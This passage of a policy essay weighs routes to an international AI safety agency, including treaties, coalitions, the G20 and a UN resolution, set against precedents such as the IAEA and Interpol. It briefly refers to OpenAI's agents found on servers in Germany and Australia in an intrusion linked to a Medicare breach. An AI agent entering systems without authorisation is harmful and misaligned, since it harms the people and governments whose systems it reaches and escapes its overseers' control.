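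The deal makes it harder to argue that the two governments will never cooperate on AI safety, but it also reduces their need for an agency. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, without founding an organisation to run it. But a hotline only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The deal's hotline also excludes the other 191 members of the UN. If it had existed in August, it would not have required anyone to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

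Britain has the most ambitious diplomatic plan of the large AI countries outside the two leaders. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the G20 presidency. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain agreed on 12 November to work more closely with Norway, one of the two countries behind the September call, on subjects including international governance. A G20 agreement would be influential because the group includes the United States, China, Russia and India. But the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, and Britain would need American consent to nearly every sentence.

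President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November behind a joint declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three areas of consensus: a predictable regulatory framework, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous evaluation standards. Its signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Canada issued the same text as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

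*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris declaration and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, which is true of declarations generally. Still, the companies have now endorsed incident reporting and verification as urgent aims, and a government that later proposes a law on either can remind them of that.

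At the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. A Secretary-General can propose a text and bring governments together, but cannot make them agree.

The table separates the three kinds of support. "Not stated" means that the position in these statements is silent on the point.

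| | Talks | Common standards | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders behind the September call | Yes | Yes | Willing to explore one |
| United States | Yes, within limits | Compares testing methods with nine partners | No |
| China | Yes, mainly through the UN | Yes, by broad consensus | Has founded one for cooperation; no stated view on one that verifies |
| Russia | Yes, among governments | Wants each state to set its own controls | Not stated |
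| France | Yes | Yes | Wants a "mechanism" under the UN |
| Britain | Yes | Yes, a single global set | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Altman has said the world may need something like the IAEA |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Wants verification systems; form not stated |
| Guterres | Yes | Yes, as part of a framework | Favoured one in 2023 |

Nearly everyone in the table accepts talks, and most accept common standards. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies do not agree on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. The last disagreement matters most for an agency, because two governments that fear the same accident can still each insist on writing the rules.

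### Five routes to an agency

Supporters could start an agency in at least five ways, each with a precedent. The dates below run from the first formal proposal or meeting to the creation of the body or its main rules.

| Route | Who has to consent | Precedent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Every state that joins, and any that the text makes essential | IAEA, December 1953 to July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
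| Framework convention with later protocols | Every state that joins, once for the convention and again for each protocol | Ozone treaties, March 1985 to January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Coalition of willing states | Its members | International Renewable Energy Agency, April 2008 to July 2010 | 2 years 3 months |
| Growth out of the network of institutes | The governments that run the institutes | Interpol, 1923 to 1971 | 48 years |
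| General Assembly resolution | A majority of UN members voting, or two-thirds on important questions | UN Environment Programme, June to December 1972 | 6 months |

A universal treaty would give an agency the firmest legal basis. Governments would agree on a mandate, draft a statute, adopt it at a conference, and then sign and ratify it. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, but the Soviet Union at first wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons. The United States began drafting the statute with seven countries that had uranium or nuclear expertise. The Soviet Union changed its mind, and in early 1956 it helped to revise the draft in Washington with eleven other states, including India and Brazil. A conference of 81 states adopted the Statute that October.

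The weak point of a universal treaty is ratification. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have signed but never ratified, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. Its preparatory commission has built a worldwide sensor network that detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

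The clause on ratification therefore deserves as much attention as the agency's powers. Suppose the United States and China each have a 30% chance of ratifying, independently of each other. If the treaty needs both, its chance of taking effect is:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%

If the treaty instead needs any ten of the 20 countries behind the September call, and each has a 60% chance of ratifying, the chance that it takes effect rises to about 87%. The percentages are invented, and real governments watch each other rather than decide independently, but requiring both leading powers to ratify is clearly a great risk. If that requirement is dropped, though, the treaty may take effect without them.

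A framework convention postpones the hardest decisions. States first agree on aims, a regular conference and a secretariat, and add detailed duties later in protocols, which are separate treaties under the convention. They could add a protocol on incident reports, for example, without reopening the convention itself. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published such a plan in 2024 as *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors wanted states to commit to sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future.

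The ozone treaties are the best example of this method working. States signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, when they could not yet agree to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited those gases and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It took effect in January 1989. The method has worked much less well for the 1992 climate convention. Its first protocol, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005. The United States never ratified the protocol, which set no emission limits for China.

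The two cases differ in whether companies had a substitute to sell. The American company DuPont, the largest maker of the ozone-depleting gases, came to support limits because it expected to sell substitutes. Fossil fuels had no equally cheap substitute, and frontier models have none at present. If a protocol barred a developer from training a more capable model, the developer would have nothing equally good to sell instead. Incident reporting costs companies less, so it is closer to the ozone case. The risk with a framework convention is that governments sign it and meet every year but never write a protocol that imposes duties.

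A coalition of willing states avoids both problems by leaving out states that refuse. The members would adopt a short charter, appoint a small staff, agree on tests and contact points, and invite others to join. Germany, Denmark and Spain took a similar approach to renewable energy. After preparatory talks in Berlin in April 2008, 75 states signed the founding statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in Bonn in January 2009. The United States signed five months later, and China became a member in 2014. The three countries that led the effort also signed the September call on AI.

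The large states had little to lose by joining IRENA, because it supplies data and advice and does not carry out inspections. An AI coalition with stricter aims should expect fewer states to join later. Members can also leave. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from IRENA.

The European Union could lead a coalition, since it already has binding rules. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Partner countries might adopt equivalent rules, lend testers to the Commission's AI Office and receive its warnings in return. The office would gradually become a shared agency. Companies could not easily ignore it, because they want European customers.

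One weakness of an EU-led coalition is that its partners would be following rules they had no part in writing. Kenya or Singapore might accept that for a few years but would presumably want votes eventually, and the EU cannot give outsiders votes on its own law. The United States would be another obstacle, since President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. A separate charter, with the EU as one member among many, would take longer to negotiate but would suit the partners better.

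An agency could grow out of the network of national institutes without a founding conference. The network's ten members could set up a permanent office, publish joint test results that name the models, keep incident contacts on call and admit new institutes. A treaty could come much later. No parliament ever ratified a founding treaty for Interpol, which police officials meeting in Vienna founded in 1923 as a commission to exchange information about criminals. It adopted its present constitution in 1956, and the UN recognised it as an intergovernmental organisation in 1971.

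The institutes have the skills that an agency would need, and they are used to working together. But much of the network's value depends on the American institute's access to unreleased models. If the other members tried to give the network authority over developers, the United States would probably object or leave. China would have little reason to join a body whose methods others had chosen. Police forces took 48 years to make a similar change, but the institutes have less time because AI systems become much more capable every few months.

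The General Assembly is the quickest place to start. Governments would propose a resolution, negotiate the text and vote, and no state has a veto. In June 1972 a conference in Stockholm recommended a UN body for the environment, and the General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme that December. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in September's general debate mentioned AI, while only five delegations mentioned it four years earlier. Governments that mention AI won't necessarily vote for an agency.

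A resolution could expand the scientific panel's staff, create an incident desk in the UN's digital office, or start negotiations on a treaty, but it could not oblige a company or a government to respond to that desk. The new body would also depend on a UN budget to which the United States still owed billions of dollars in the autumn. It could be converted into a stronger organisation, but slowly. The General Assembly founded the UN Industrial Development Organization by resolution in 1966, and it became a separate agency with its own treaty only in 1985.

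Combining these routes would be easier than choosing between them. The institutes could draft the tests, a coalition could adopt them, and the General Assembly could open treaty talks at the same time. The 2027 calendar would suit such a plan. Governments are to negotiate "common understandings" at the Global Dialogue in New York in May. Britain leads the G20 all year, the General Assembly is to review the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September, and Guterres's year ends in November. But no government has yet put its name to a published draft statute, and the IAEA's founders took more than two and a half years after Eisenhower's speech to agree on a text.

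### Starting without the United States or China

The quicker routes are likely to begin without the United States, China or both. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall accept this and argue that neither country should be able to delay the start. Sceptics reply that an agency without the countries that build frontier AI would have little control over how it is developed.

The UN scientific panel's figures on the largest AI supercomputers give a rough measure of what would be missing.

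| Members | Computing power inside the agency | Frontier developers under members' laws |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 100% | All |
| All but China | 85% | American but not Chinese |
| All but the United States | 25% | Chinese but not American |
| All but both | 10% | Hardly any |

An inspector who could enter only the data centres in the bottom row would see very little of what matters. A limit on training that applied only to those centres would do more harm than good, because it would restrain companies that are behind the leaders but not the leaders themselves. Governments might also relax too early, because a minister who has just opened an agency would find it hard to tell voters that it cannot examine the most dangerous models.

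Sceptics also expect trouble from powerful states that do not join. Fu's remark about cliques suggests that China would see a coalition of mostly Western states as one. In 2025 the United States, which never joined the International Criminal Court, imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges over cases against Americans and Israelis. If an AI agency published an unwelcome finding about an American model, similar sanctions might prevent its director from using American banks or cloud computing.

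The case for starting anyway depends on which tasks the agency takes on. Computing power matters for inspecting data centres but hardly at all for collecting reports from victims. Germany and Australia both signed the September call and had evidence of OpenAI's agents on servers in their own countries. An incident desk with only those two members could have connected the cases without help from the US government, though only after Australia had noticed its intrusion.

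The agency could also test many Chinese and American models that are already public. These tests would miss models that companies use only internally, but they would still show a small country whether the chatbot in its hospitals gives bad advice in the local language.

Access to its members' markets gives a coalition some influence over companies from countries that haven't joined. If all the members required the same test before a public hospital or ministry could buy a model, a developer would have to choose between taking the test and losing those customers. This works best with a few requirements that are easy to meet. A developer might well agree to report incidents within three days to keep the Australian and German governments as customers, but it is unlikely to delay its best model for a year to keep them.

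Finally, an existing agency gives the absent powers something to join. The Soviet Union entered the IAEA talks after the United States had begun drafting without it. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the United States was the leading nuclear power in 1954 and had reactors and uranium to offer. A coalition without the United States or China could offer a draft statute and some test results, neither of which is scarce.

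An agency that included the United States but not China could examine most frontier developers, though American companies would be the main objectors because their Chinese rivals would be exempt. An agency that included China but not the United States might look much like the organisation China has already founded. For now, American membership without China is the less likely of the two, because the American government rejects the idea of an agency, while China says it wants a framework under the UN. Supporters could test China's claim by asking it to accept one small duty, such as notifying affected states of a serious incident.

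On this evidence, a coalition would be useful for incident reports, warnings and tests of public models, but it would have little to inspect. This favours a first statute with limited powers and a clause that adds more once certain states have joined. The founders could, for example, allow inspections only once members hold 80% of the world's largest AI computing capacity. According to the UN panel's figures, no coalition could reach that share without the United States, so no member would have to admit inspectors to its data centres while the main American ones stayed closed to them.

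The case for an agency would be stronger if an American developer gave a coalition's evaluators access to a model before release, or reported an incident by the coalition's deadline although no American law required it. The case would be weaker if developers withdrew products from member countries to avoid the tests, or if after two years the agency had only confirmed what companies had already published. A serious accident could matter more than any of these events. States adopted the nuclear notification treaty five months after Chernobyl, having failed to agree on binding rules before the accident. They could act that quickly partly because the IAEA already had staff in Vienna, and experts there had already written guidelines on notification.

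The American position may also change after President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If a coalition took shape during Britain's G20 year, its agency would have about twelve months of incident reports and test results to show the next administration.
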